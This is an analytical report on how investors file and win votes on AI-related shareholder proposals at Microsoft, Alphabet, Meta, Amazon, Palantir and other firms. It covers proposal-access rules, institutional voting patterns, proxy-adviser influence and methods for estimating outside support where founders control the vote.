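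A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies based in the state require a shareholder making a proposal to hold at least $1 million of the company's shares, or 3% of its voting shares, for six months. The shareholder must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. A large pension fund could easily meet the ownership test but would still have to pay for the solicitation. These conditions would exclude most of the small investors who have filed AI proposals. Tesla and SpaceX are incorporated in Texas, so the law could affect AI campaigns at those companies.

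**Washington.** Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where shareholders can generally adopt a bylaw that the board may not repeal. This makes Washington more promising than Delaware for a lasting guarantee, because it is unsettled whether a Delaware company's shareholders can stop its board from repealing a bylaw they adopt.

### Bylaws and agreements that guarantee access

A company bylaw could copy the main parts of Rule 14a-8: who may file a proposal, by when, and on what grounds the board may refuse it. Such a bylaw would probably be valid in Delaware, since it sets a procedure and leaves the board's business decisions alone. Drafters would need to decide who settles disputes, because a board with the final say could exclude any proposal it disliked. They should also try to stop the board from rewriting the bylaw because, as McRitchie points out, many boards can amend bylaws without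 a shareholder vote.

Investors have changed voting rules company by company before. The rule that the court struck down in 2011 would have given large shareholders the right to place their own director candidates on the company's proxy card. Later that year, the SEC let shareholders propose such a right at individual companies, an approach known as "private ordering" (Posner, *Changes to Rule 14a-8 (and related rules) Allowing Shareholder Proposals*). According to McRitchie, the number of companies granting the right rose from six to about 800.

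But investors spread that right by using Rule 14a-8, and after a repeal they could not use the rule to win a replacement. Asking for an access bylaw is therefore cheapest now, while companies must still print the request. However, an investor who uses the one permitted proposal to ask for access cannot also ask about AI safety tests.

The NLPC filed a proposal at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble before a deadline of 1 May 2026, more than four months before the SEC announced its plan, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Procter & Gamble scheduled a vote for 13 October.

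Microsoft settled instead, agreeing by 23 September to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The NLPC obtained this without having to win a vote, and every other Microsoft shareholder should benefit. The religious investors behind the human rights proposal could refile it next year even if the SEC repeals the rule, provided it gets enough support on 8 December.

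The promise may be too short to help much. Microsoft usually holds its annual meeting in December, so an agreement that runs through 2027 probably protects one more meeting after this year's. A campaign that needs several years to build support would have to win an extension. Unless Microsoft writes the commitment into its bylaws, shareholders other than the NLPC may also struggle to enforce it. Still, a week after the SEC proposed to abolish the system, a large AI company agreed to keep it, which weakens the argument that shareholder proposals are an intolerable burden.

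Oracle put a similar request from the NLPC, "Preservation of Shareholder Proposal Access Rights", to its shareholders as Proposal 4 in its proxy statement of 25 September. A majority is harder to win at Oracle because its founder, Larry Ellison, owns around 40% of the shares. If he opposed the proposal and 85% of all shares were voted, it would need support from about 94% of the other shares voted. Even then, the board could refuse unless the proposal were a binding bylaw.

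At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can defeat an access bylaw on their own, so investors would have to negotiate for a promise like Microsoft's. Amazon and Apple are better places to try for a vote, because no single shareholder at either company can decide the result.

### Mailing a separate proxy card

A proponent can already bypass Rule 14a-8 by filing its own proxy statement with the SEC and sending shareholders a proxy card that includes the proposal. The rule's 500-word limit and grounds for exclusion then don't apply, but the proponent must still follow state law and the company's bylaws.

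The difficulty is getting shareholders to use the proponent's card. The Federal Register's *Universal Proxy* (2021) explains that under state law, a later proxy card cancels an earlier one. A shareholder who has returned the company's card can therefore switch to the proponent's, and can switch back by returning another company card. Under rules in force since 2022, a proponent's card can also list the company's director candidates, so shareholders give up less by switching. Companies have therefore felt more pressure to print outside proposals on their own cards, and WilmerHale says the change to Rule 14a-4(c) is meant partly to relieve that pressure.

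The cost depends on how many shareholders the proponent tries to reach. H Partners' campaign at Harley-Davidson cost about $1.5 million, and Alphabet has far more shareholders. A proponent could save money by putting its materials online and concentrating on the few dozen funds that hold the most shares. If the SEC adopts its amendment, the proponent will have less reason to mail other shareholders, because a wide mailing will no longer stop management from voting the remaining proxies.

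A group of large pension funds could easily share a bill of that size. But small investors have led most AI campaigns, and those funds have generally waited for someone else to file. A first proposal on catastrophic AI risk would be especially hard to finance this way, because nobody could predict whether it would win 3% or 30% of the vote.

### Raising a proposal at the meeting

The cheapest option is to propose the request at the shareholder meeting itself, but most large companies require notice months ahead. The company may also argue that an advisory request is not proper business under state law.

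Even if the company accepts the proposal for a vote, nearly everyone will have voted already, as probably happened with the proposal for an AI council at Amazon. Under the amended Rule 14a-4(c), shareholders would at least see a short description of such a proposal, written by the company. The proponent would get a few minutes to address the directors in public, and might do better to ask about safety tests than to force a vote that management could later cite as proof that investors did not care.

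## Winning votes from other shareholders

No founder can decide a vote alone at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, so a proposal that reaches the ballot has some chance of passing. The proponent needs support from fund managers, pension funds and individuals who together own trillions of dollars of shares.

### Who holds the votes

Microsoft's three largest shareholders all manage index funds. Glass Lewis (2024) listed Vanguard with 9.1% of the shares, BlackRock with 7.5% and State Street with 3.9%, and reported that company insiders held almost none. Together, the three managers hold about 20% of the shares, but they cast a larger share of the votes because many other owners don't vote.

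At the company's December 2025 meeting, shareholders could have voted 7.43 billion shares, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025), the type of filing in which companies report voting results. The owners of 1.1 billion took no part. Another 1.1 billion were broker non-votes, shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote such shares on the choice of auditor but not on a shareholder proposal. That left about 5.1 billion votes for and against the most popular proposal, a request for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records. If the three managers still held the same stakes and voted all of them, they cast nearly 30% of those votes.

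The proposal got 27.5% of the vote. If the three managers all opposed it, support among everyone else was about 39%, and the managers' votes would have raised the total to about 57%, enough to pass. Index managers don't always cast all their votes the same way, because they let some clients choose how to vote. Still, a proponent who cannot persuade any of the three needs roughly 70% of the remaining votes to win.

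Public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds own less but support proposals more readily. Norway's fund held 1.35% of Microsoft in June 2025, a $50 billion stake that made it the eighth-largest shareholder, Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters. Some pension funds also file their own proposals and can afford to go to court over them. In 2026 New York City's funds sued the telephone company AT&T for leaving their proposal on workforce data off the ballot, got it restored and won 28.7% of the vote.

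Individual shareholders are the hardest group to reach, and companies have begun to compete for their votes. Exxon Mobil now lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, estimates that Exxon's drive to get individuals voting covered about 3% of its shares, and thinks it contributed to the board's strong results that year. The Texas Stock Exchange has proposed that its member brokers vote the shares of customers who gave no instructions in the same proportions as the shares of those who did. At a company like Microsoft, that could add a very large number of votes, probably to management's benefit if the individuals who do vote tend to trust the board.

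In April 2024 the British pension provider PensionBee surveyed savers, whose fund managers normally vote on their behalf, and found that 45% supported a proposal for an AI committee on Amazon's board. The proposal got about 10% of the actual vote, according to FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers' Concerns Surrounding AI*. It is easy to agree with a survey question, and the respondents probably hadn't read Amazon's counterargument, so the gap overstates the disagreement between savers and managers. But it is large enough to suggest that managers are more cautious about these proposals than many of the people whose money they invest.

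Proxy advisers own no shares, but many investors read their recommendations before voting, and some follow them automatically. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) compares results across about 3,000 US companies. Proposals on social issues averaged 34% support when the proxy adviser ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them. Environmental proposals averaged 33% and 14%. Cooley warns that this is only a correlation. ISS and investors may like the same proposals, and a large asset manager with its own analysts may ignore the advice.

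### Asking for their support

A proponent can begin with fund managers' voting records, which show who has supported similar requests and who came close enough to supporting them to be worth calling. American fund managers must publish their votes every year, and those from the spring season become available around September.

The campaign usually starts when the company publishes its proxy statement. The proponent writes a memo of a few pages that answers the board's objections, sends it to the staff who decide votes at the big funds, and asks to speak with them. Proponents also brief analysts at the proxy advisers before those firms issue their recommendations. In 2024 Open MIC addressed all of these groups when campaigning for the misinformation proposals at Meta and Alphabet, as it describes in *Generative artificial intelligence misinformation and disinformation*. Small investors often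 rely on allies to circulate their memos. ICCR and As You Sow publish collections of these memos, and the collections will matter more if the SEC stops accepting notices of exempt solicitation.

An early promise of support from a respected fund can help persuade others. The investor network PRI lets its members declare and explain their votes in its database before a meeting, according to its page for Microsoft's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*. Norway's fund also publishes its votes in advance. The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* describes these announcements as a public signal as much as a ballot.

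However, an investor's declaration of how it will vote can come too late to change much. *Norway* (Skjeseth, 2025) records that Bloomberg reported the Norwegian fund's decision on one of the human rights proposals at Microsoft on 30 November 2025, five days before the meeting. Many institutions would already have voted by then. A proponent would do better to ask for such a declaration several weeks before the meeting.

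### How the largest funds have voted on AI

The three big index managers have almost never supported an AI proposal. Sustainalytics' *Proxy Voting Insights Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025) examined votes on 15 such proposals, at companies including Apple, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. BlackRock supported one, and Vanguard and State Street appear to have supported none, not even the unions' requests for transparency at Apple and Netflix, which were the most popular AI proposals at companies without a controlling founder.

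Other managers supported far more of the proposals, with averages of 30% among 20 American managers and 77% among 15 European ones. A proponent might therefore gain more from a week of calls to managers in Paris, Amsterdam and London than from another meeting with Vanguard. But European funds own too little of the big American technology companies to win a vote by themselves.

Norway's fund, run by Norges Bank Investment Management, publishes a reason for many of its votes, which makes it the easiest large investor to learn from. At Microsoft, it supported a report on AI misinformation in 2023 and 2024. Each year from 2023 to 2025, it also supported a report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems. In 2024 it opposed a request about the sources of Microsoft's AI data, and in 2025 it opposed a similar request about how the company oversees that data. In both years it also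 voted against a report on selling AI tools to the oil and gas industry.

According to its explanations for its votes at Microsoft, the fund supports a reasonable request for disclosure when the company's existing reporting does not meet the fund's needs as an investor. It votes against a proposal if it sees no significant gap in how the company manages or reports the risk, or if the proposal would "impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods". A proponent who wanted a report on tests for dangerous AI abilities could design the request to meet these criteria by listing the facts that Microsoft has not published and leaving the choice of tests to the company.

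The fund supports some human rights proposals and opposes others. In 2025 it backed Microsoft's board against a proposal on checking how customers use the company's technology, and the following year it supported a human rights review at Palantir and Zevin's proposal at Alphabet. The wording of the requests and the companies' existing disclosures differed, so these votes don't necessarily mean the fund changed its mind.

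### Results at companies without a controlling founder

The table covers AI proposals and the two human rights proposals at Microsoft about its cloud and AI business. Microsoft's 2025 figures come from its Form 8-K. PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation* gives the 2023 vote, and ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"* gives the Apple result. Amazon's 2025 and 2026 results come from Glass Lewis, and those for Digital Realty, which owns data centres, come from Westcott.

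| Date | Company | Request, with lead proponent where known | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation (Arjuna Capital) | 21.2% |
| February 2024 | Apple | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines (AFL-CIO) | 37.5% |
| May 2024 | Amazon | Board committee on AI risks | About 10% |
| June 2024 | Netflix | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines (AFL-CIO) | About 43% |
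| May 2025 | Amazon | Report on meeting climate targets despite AI's energy use | 20.1% |
| 2025 | Digital Realty | Report on water risks (NorthStar Asset Management) | 10.4% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records (an individual) | 27.5% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on whether human rights checks prevent customer misuse (religious and other investors) | 26.3% |
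| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |
| May 2026 | Amazon | Report on meeting climate targets despite AI's energy use | 18.4% |
| May 2026 | Amazon | Advisory council on AI that includes workers (raised at the meeting) | 0.001% |
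| First half of 2026 | Digital Realty | Report on water risks (NorthStar Asset Management) | 22.5% |
| June 2026 | Walmart | Report on how AI affects workers' well-being (United for Respect) | Rejected |

The proposal for a worker council at Amazon did receive 0.001% of the vote, but the figure is almost meaningless and isn't evidence that investors dislike worker councils. Joan Morris, a warehouse worker from Georgia, presented the idea as a floor proposal, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*. Amazon's *Proxy Statement* (2026) asked for votes on four other shareholder proposals, so investors who voted in advance had no line for the council on their cards. Westcott leaves the result out of its table of votes for the season.

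Walmart is a borderline case for this table because its founder's family owns nearly half the shares. Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026) gives preliminary results without a percentage, but the proposal would have clearly lost even with strong support from other investors.

The unions' requests at Apple and Netflix won the most votes, probably because a cautious fund manager can easily support a request for disclosure. Timing may also have helped, as Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Glass Lewis thinks the strikes are why proponents turned to media companies the following year. At Amazon, a request to set up a committee got half as much support as a later request to explain how the company would keep its climate promises.

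None of these votes was about catastrophic risk. The closest were the two human rights votes at Microsoft, where investors asked what customers might do with powerful technology. A proposal about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon would raise a related concern, and 26% is a reasonable guess at the support its backers might hope for if they prepared well. Support could easily be much lower, because the Microsoft campaigners could cite news reports of actual misuse.

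### Why average support fell

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Founder control keeps all three averages low. If a founder with 55% of the votes opposes a proposal, and 40% of the other votes are cast for it, the proposal gets 18% of the total. But the founders of Alphabet and Meta had control in all three years, so their control does not explain the fall in support.

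Most of the fall in average support from 9.8% to 7.6% in 2026 probably came from a change in which proposals shareholders voted on. Glass Lewis and Westcott together report ten AI-related votes at the three companies in 2026. These average 7.6%, so they are very likely the votes behind Glass Lewis's figure. Five repeated proposals from 2025, namely the climate request at all three companies and the request about AI data at Alphabet and Meta. Support for those five averaged about 10.8% in 2025 and 11.0% in 2026. The other five averaged 4.1%. They included Amazon's floor proposal and a request about Alphabet's water use from Inspire Investing, a conservative fund manager, which got 1.5%. Excluding only the floor proposal, the 2026 average would have been 8.4%.

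The drop between 2024 and 2025 was much larger and is harder to explain. Some of it may also come from which proposals Glass Lewis counted. The best-known AI proposals of 2024 at these companies won 17% of the vote at Meta, 18% and 19% at Alphabet and 10% at Amazon, all below the reported average of 21.4%. Glass Lewis includes proposals only indirectly related to AI, and some of those must have done considerably better.

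**More demanding requests.** Glass Lewis argues that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proponent has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. The 3.7% vote on Alphabet's audit committee fits that view. So do the votes on misinformation proposals at the company. A request for a report got 18% in 2024, while a request for an outside assessment got 9.3% in 2026. Climate proposals also offer some support. Westcott finds that ISS supported four in 2026, up from none in 2025, and that these generally made less explicit requests, such as disclosing emissions. One of them, at the housebuilder NVR, got 47.1%.

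But the requests at Amazon and Digital Realty were no more demanding than many that did well in 2024. One got about 20% of the vote twice, and the other more than doubled its support. The wording seems to explain some of the weakest results better than it explains the overall trend.

Conservative groups have filed a growing share of environmental and social proposals, and most get very few votes. At technology companies, their proposals on social issues averaged 2% support in 2026, according to Cooley. Including several of these in a list of AI proposals would sharply lower the average, even if no investor had changed its mind.

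But the proponent's politics matter less than that figure suggests. The National Legal and Policy Center's request about AI data got 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet, more than any of the three proposals that left-leaning investors had filed there on surveillance, misinformation and board oversight. ISS supported the conservative group's request and opposed the other three. Mainstream investors seem willing to vote for a conservative proposal when they think it deals with an ordinary business risk.

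**Investors turning away from social issues.** Average support for environmental and social proposals fell for four years before levelling off at about 10% in 2026, or 15.2% excluding conservative proposals. Investor sentiment has really changed, and this almost certainly reduced support for AI proposals too. But the three largest index managers had supported almost no AI proposals to begin with, so most of the votes that AI proposals lost must have come from other investors.

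*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for all shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, based on data from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. This appears to contradict the idea of a retreat, but the average includes proposals on matters such as voting rules, which get far more support than social ones. Since investors filed 32% fewer environmental and social proposals than the year before, the average would have risen even if every investor had voted as before. The Broadridge figure does show that investors haven't turned against shareholder proposals in general.

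**Pressure on proxy advisers.** ISS supported 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, but only 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Support for AI proposals fell most at the same time as ISS's support dropped. Cooley's figures give a rough estimate of the possible effect. If a social proposal gets 34% of the vote with ISS's support and 10% without it, the average should be about 20% when ISS supports 43% of proposals and about 12% when it supports 10%. The effect would be smaller at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders' votes don't depend on ISS. The calculation also assumes that investors were following ISS, but both may have been reacting to the same proposals or politics.

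Politicians have tried to weaken proxy advisers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that imposes extra disclosure requirements on them, and more than a dozen other states have pursued similar laws. Most of these laws would make an adviser publish a written financial analysis whenever it disagreed with a company's board. ISS and Glass Lewis have persuaded courts to block the laws in Texas, Indiana and Kansas for now.

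These laws cannot have caused the drop in the spring of 2025. A court suspended the Texas law for ISS and Glass Lewis that autumn, and those in Indiana and Kansas were not due to take effect until July 2026. The advisers may have become more cautious because they expected such attacks, but we can't tell that from their recommendations alone. In 2026 ISS also formally ended its default support for several kinds of proposal, including those on human rights. Westcott thinks the new policy only described what ISS was already doing.

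The laws have had a clearer effect on a smaller voting service, run by As You Sow. The Texas injunction covers only ISS and Glass Lewis, so in 2025 As You Sow told subscribers that it would temporarily vote with management on everything at companies based or incorporated in Texas, including Tesla. Investors who chose the service to support social proposals would, in effect, have been voting against them.

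ISS's change of course is the most plausible single cause of the drop in 2025, and the addition of weak proposals explains most of the smaller drop in 2026. A new proponent can address both by making a modest request that ISS supports, which has a much better chance than the recent averages suggest.

### The human rights campaign at Microsoft

At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, 60 shareholders asked for a report on how well its human rights checks work "in preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of its AI and cloud products. The full request appears in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. A separate proposal, filed by an individual according to GeekWire, concerned Microsoft's plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records. The two proposals won 26.3% and 27.5% of the vote, about twice as much as any other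 shareholder proposal at the meeting.

The 60 shareholders who filed the proposal owned about $80 million of Microsoft's shares, or around 160,000 shares at the price implied by the Norwegian fund's holding. Shareholders cast 1.34 billion votes for the proposal, so the filers contributed roughly one in every 8,000. Nearly all the support came from institutions that had done nothing publicly to start the campaign.

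Norway's fund voted for the report on data centres but against the report on Microsoft's checks, saying it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed or reported the risk. With the fund's support, the second proposal would have received about 28% of the vote, so the fund's opposition hurt the campaign's prestige more than its vote count.

The proponents filed again for 2026, with holdings of more than $300 million, almost four times the previous year's. Since the number of filers fell slightly, the increase must come from larger investors joining or existing ones buying more. The larger holdings make almost no difference to the vote count, but a fund manager may take a request more seriously if other substantial investors have signed it.

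Investor Advocates for Social Justice published the group's case on 26 October, about a week after Microsoft's proxy statement appeared. The case had to show that Microsoft's checks were still inadequate, even though the company had spent the past year investigating the Israeli military's use of its cloud and had published a summary. The group argues that the problem extends beyond one customer. It cites reports that US immigration authorities tripled their reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025, and that Microsoft provided services to Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company linked to the repression of Uyghurs. It also says that employees had raised the risks in Gaza since 2024, before the company acted, and that Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests. The company will have more trouble finding misuse if staff are afraid to report it.

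This is a stronger argument for an assessment than a list of controversial customers would be, because it points to a specific way the checks might fail. Some of the evidence is less useful. Microsoft's dismissal of protesters may be better evidence of how it handles protest than of whether it listens to concerns raised through internal channels. The campaign also relies heavily on press reports, which Microsoft can dispute and investors cannot easily check.

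On 5 December the Anti-Defamation League welcomed recommendations by the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis to vote against two human rights proposals that the League describes as related to Israel, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Many investors will have the advisers' reports when they vote.

Microsoft's shareholders meet on 8 December (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*, 2026), so there is no result as of 5 December. Across the market, social proposals that ISS opposed averaged 10% support in 2026, so a fall from last year's 26% is quite likely. A result above 20% would be impressive, because it would mean that many institutions had rejected both firms' advice. A result near 10% would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that Microsoft's investigation had satisfied investors or only that they had followed ISS. If this counts as the second vote on the subject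 in five years, the proponents need at least 15% to be sure they can file again.

### What a large minority vote can achieve

Too few AI proposals have won large votes to show clearly how boards respond. The cases so far suggest that around 20% of the vote can keep a subject under discussion and may encourage a company to publish something.

Five months after the misinformation proposal received 21% of votes, Microsoft released its first Responsible AI Transparency Report. Open MIC acknowledged that the report gave more information about how the company develops and releases generative AI, but found that it did not adequately meet the proposal's main demands, and filed the request again. The vote may have had little to do with the report, since Microsoft had promised the White House an annual report of this kind in July 2023, months before shareholders voted. At Amazon, a request on AI and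 climate targets received around 20% of votes twice, and the board opposed it both times.

Votes nearer 40% are more awkward for a board. They pass the 30% level at which Glass Lewis expects a response, and they usually mean that most investors outside the biggest index managers disagree with the company. A board will often meet its large shareholders to find out what they want, then describe those meetings in the next proxy statement. Apple published a short set of responsible AI principles in June 2024, four months after the 37.5% vote. The principles met part of the unions' request, but Apple was launching its own generative AI features that month and would have had good reason to publish some principles anyway.

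A company can disregard even a proposal that wins nearly half the vote. A shareholder proposal on lobbying at Amazon got 47% in 2022, and four years later the company kept a proposal on the same subject off its ballot. A majority is much harder to ignore. Arjuna Capital had earlier backed a successful proposal that led Microsoft to commission and publish a report on its handling of sexual harassment and gender discrimination, according to GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*.

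## Working out what a vote means when founders control the company

At Alphabet and Meta, a shareholder proposal cannot win a majority unless a founder votes for it. All 20 shareholder proposals on the two companies' 2026 ballots failed. The reported percentages combine the votes of one or two founders with those of everyone else, so anyone who wants to know how the other investors voted has to take the founders' votes out first.

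### Share classes at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta both have a class of shares that carry ten votes each and do not trade on a stock exchange. Alphabet also has a class with no votes. The table uses figures from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, and from Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Share of all votes |
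|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Class A | 1 | 5.82 billion | 41% |
| Alphabet Class B | 10 | 836 million | 59% |
| Alphabet Class C | 0 | 5.46 billion | None |
| Meta Class A | 1 | 2.20 billion | 39% |
| Meta Class B | 10 | 342 million | 61% |

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own about 6% of Alphabet but had 52.9% of the votes at its June 2026 meeting, according to Glass Lewis. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and had 60.8% of the votes. Alphabet pays its staff in non-voting Class C shares, so issuing more of them doesn't reduce the founders' control. In June, shareholders approved another 200 million.

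Neither of Alphabet's founders holds a majority of the votes. Alphabet disclosed in April that Page had 27.4% and Brin 25.3%. If Page had backed a proposal that Brin opposed, it would have needed about 47% of the other votes to pass. With only Brin's support, it would have needed about 53%. Campaigners at Alphabet therefore need the support of only one founder, along with about half of the other votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg's vote decides the outcome.

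### Estimating outside support

Outside support is the share of votes in favour among shareholders other than the controlling founders or insiders. If the founders vote against a proposal, every vote in favour comes from someone else, so:

Outside support = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes cast)

Take the National Legal and Policy Center's request about AI data at Alphabet, which got 12.3%:

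- The founders held 52.9% of all votes, and 91.3% of all votes were present at the meeting.
- The founders therefore cast about 58% of the votes (52.9 ÷ 91.3), and everyone else cast about 42%.
- Dividing 12.3% by 42% gives outside support of about 29%.

Even if every outside shareholder at the meeting had backed the request, it would have got only 42% and failed.

At Meta, 92.2% of the votes were present, so Zuckerberg cast about 66% of the votes counted and everyone else cast 34%. The same request got 10.2% there, or about 30% of outsiders' votes. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee got 3.7%, or about 9% of outsiders' votes, which is a poor result even with the founders excluded.

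It is safe to assume that the founders voted against these proposals. At Alphabet, the AI data request got about 1.5 billion votes in favor, while Page and Brin each held more than 3.5 billion, so neither can have voted for it. Neither can have abstained or skipped the vote, because too few votes were abstentions or missing. At Meta, the request got 504 million votes in favor, far fewer than the 3.4 billion Zuckerberg held.

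### More exact figures from the vote counts

The formula slightly underestimates outside support if the founders' share is based on turnout. Turnout includes broker non-votes, which don't count for or against a shareholder proposal. Alphabet had 580 million of them in 2026 and Meta had 213 million. Excluding broker non-votes, the founders' share of the votes for and against was about 61% at Alphabet and 69% at Meta.

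The last column of the table avoids this problem by subtracting the founders' votes from the votes against. The vote counts come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and Alphabet's equivalent. Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026) gives the same adjusted figures for Meta.

| Proposal | Reported support | Outside support, from turnout | Outside support, from vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|
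| **Alphabet** | | | |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 9% | 10% |
| Customer and user data (Zevin) | 6.0% | 14% | 15% |
| Climate targets and AI's energy use | 7.4% | 18% | 19% |
| AI misinformation | 9.3% | 22% | 24% |
| Data used to build AI | 12.3% | 29% | 31% |
| One vote per share | 31.2% | 74% | 79% |
| **Meta** | | | |
| Human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 12% | 14% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% | 21% |
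| Climate targets and AI's energy use | 6.9% | 20% | 22% |
| Data used to build AI | 10.2% | 30% | 33% |
| Voting results by share class | 20.1% | 59% | 65% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 78% | 85% |

The adjusted results look much like those at companies without a controlling founder, which is a good reason to trust the method. A climate request that Trillium and its allies made at three companies in 2026 got 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, 19% of the outside vote at Alphabet and 22% at Meta. The misinformation request got 24% of the outside vote at Alphabet, and a milder version got 21% at Microsoft in 2023.

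The founders alone defeated the proposals for one vote per share, which most other shareholders supported. But outside shareholders rejected every AI proposal, by about two to one even on the proposals with the most support. Founder control makes the AI proposals look less popular than they are, but all of them would very probably still have failed if each share had carried one vote.

### Why estimates for equal voting at Alphabet range from 74% to 96%

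*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that 96% of outside votes favoured one vote per share, while the formula gives 74% when it uses turnout. Leaving out broker non-votes raises the 74% to 79%, which explains a small part of the gap.

The rest comes from the other owners of ten-vote shares. Page and Brin hold about 90% of Class B, and the remaining 88 million shares carry 878 million votes. John Doerr, a venture capitalist who sits on Alphabet's board, controls about a quarter of those votes. The other owners are not directors or executives, and the proxy statement does not name them. The analysis assumes that all of these owners voted with the board and removes their votes along with the founders'.

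Alphabet doesn't report results by class, so nobody outside the company can check that assumption. If it is right, about 96% of Class A votes were in favour. If all the other Class B owners instead voted for the proposal, Class A support was about 74%, which happens to match the estimate from turnout. Either way, a large majority of Class A votes favoured equal voting rights.

The 96% estimate also implies that about 145 million Class A votes were cast against the proposal. BlackRock held about 357 million Class A shares when it last reported its stake, so it must have cast most of its votes in favour. That is plausible, because equal voting is much easier for an index manager to support than a request about AI.

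The choice of method matters more when opinion is divided. In the same analysis, most outside votes opposed Alphabet's executive pay, with 41% in favour. If only the founders' votes are removed, support is about 52%. For the AI data request, support among Class A shareholders could have been between 16% and 38%, depending on how the other Class B owners voted. The upper end is more likely, since long-standing insiders probably tend to follow the board.

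This problem hardly arises at Meta, because Zuckerberg owns nearly all of its Class B shares.

### How founders' votes block refiling

Founders' votes also make it harder for a defeated proposal to return to the ballot. Based on the 2026 votes for and against the AI data requests, this is how much outside support each refiling level requires:

| Support needed to refile | Outside support needed at Alphabet | Outside support needed at Meta |
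|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 16% |
| 15% | 38% | 48% |
| 25% | 64% | 81% |

Using turnout instead gives somewhat lower figures for the top level, about 59% at Alphabet and 73% at Meta. On either calculation, a proposal that has already gone to a vote three times needs support from a clear majority of outside shareholders to stay on the ballot, compared with a quarter of the votes at Microsoft.

Nearly a third of outside votes at both Alphabet and Meta supported the AI data request, which would clear every level at a company without a controlling founder. But both companies can leave it off their 2027 ballots because, with the founders' votes counted, it fell short of the 15% required after two votes. A campaign to build support over several years for action on catastrophic AI risk would face the same problem, so it might do better to start at Microsoft or Amazon.

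### Palantir and the 56% claim

Palantir's founders, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, own about 7% of its shares but cast almost exactly half the votes. Besides shares that carry one or ten votes each, the company has about a million Class F shares, which a trust holds for the founders. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that on a shareholder proposal, the Class F shares get as many votes as it takes to bring the founders' total to 49.999999% of the votes present. In 2026 that could have been anything from zero to 1.27 billion votes, and the maximum works out to about 1,260 votes per Class F share.

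If a campaign persuades more outside shareholders to vote, the founders' votes increase too. When the founders oppose a proposal, it can pass only if nearly every outside vote supports it. The trust follows the instructions of any two founders who agree, so a proponent would have to persuade at least two of the three founders.

At Palantir's June 2026 meeting, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked the company to assess the human rights effects of its products. The request got about 13% of the vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which supported the sisters, announced that 56% of shareholders who weren't insiders had voted for it.

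The 56% figure is almost certainly too high. The founders cast about half the votes, so support among outside shareholders was roughly twice the reported support, or about 26%. It may have been a few points higher, depending on how Palantir treated broker non-votes when it calculated the founders' share. For 56% to be right, outside shareholders would have had to cast only about 23% of the votes.

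The error seems to come from the share ownership table the group used. The group subtracted all the insiders' shares listed there, but the table includes shares that insiders could soon acquire through options and stock awards. These carry no votes until the insiders acquire them. Karp's 87 million Class B shares, for example, include 34.5 million that he had only an option to buy. In total, the table credits directors and executives with 157 million Class B shares, though only 100 million existed. By subtracting votes that nobody had cast, the group made the opposition among outsiders look much smaller than it was.

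A quarter of the outside vote is still a respectable result, about the same as the 26.3% that a similar request got at Microsoft in 2025. The supporters included Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the California pension fund CalPERS and New York City's pension funds. The proponents would do better to use the lower number, because Palantir could easily discredit the higher one.

Palantir has refused to carry out the assessment, saying its confidentiality agreements prevent it. The sisters filed the request again in October 2026. If it gets 13% again, it will fall short of the 15% it needs to be filed another time. Reaching 15% at Palantir requires support from about 30% of outside votes.

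### Shopify

The Canadian e-commerce company Shopify is a less extreme case. In 2022 its shareholders approved an arrangement that gave co-founder Tobi Lütke 40% of the votes through his Class B shares and a special founder share. In June 2026 they rejected a proposal that the company pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that SHARE, which filed the proposal for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, said it had expected to lose because of the share structure.

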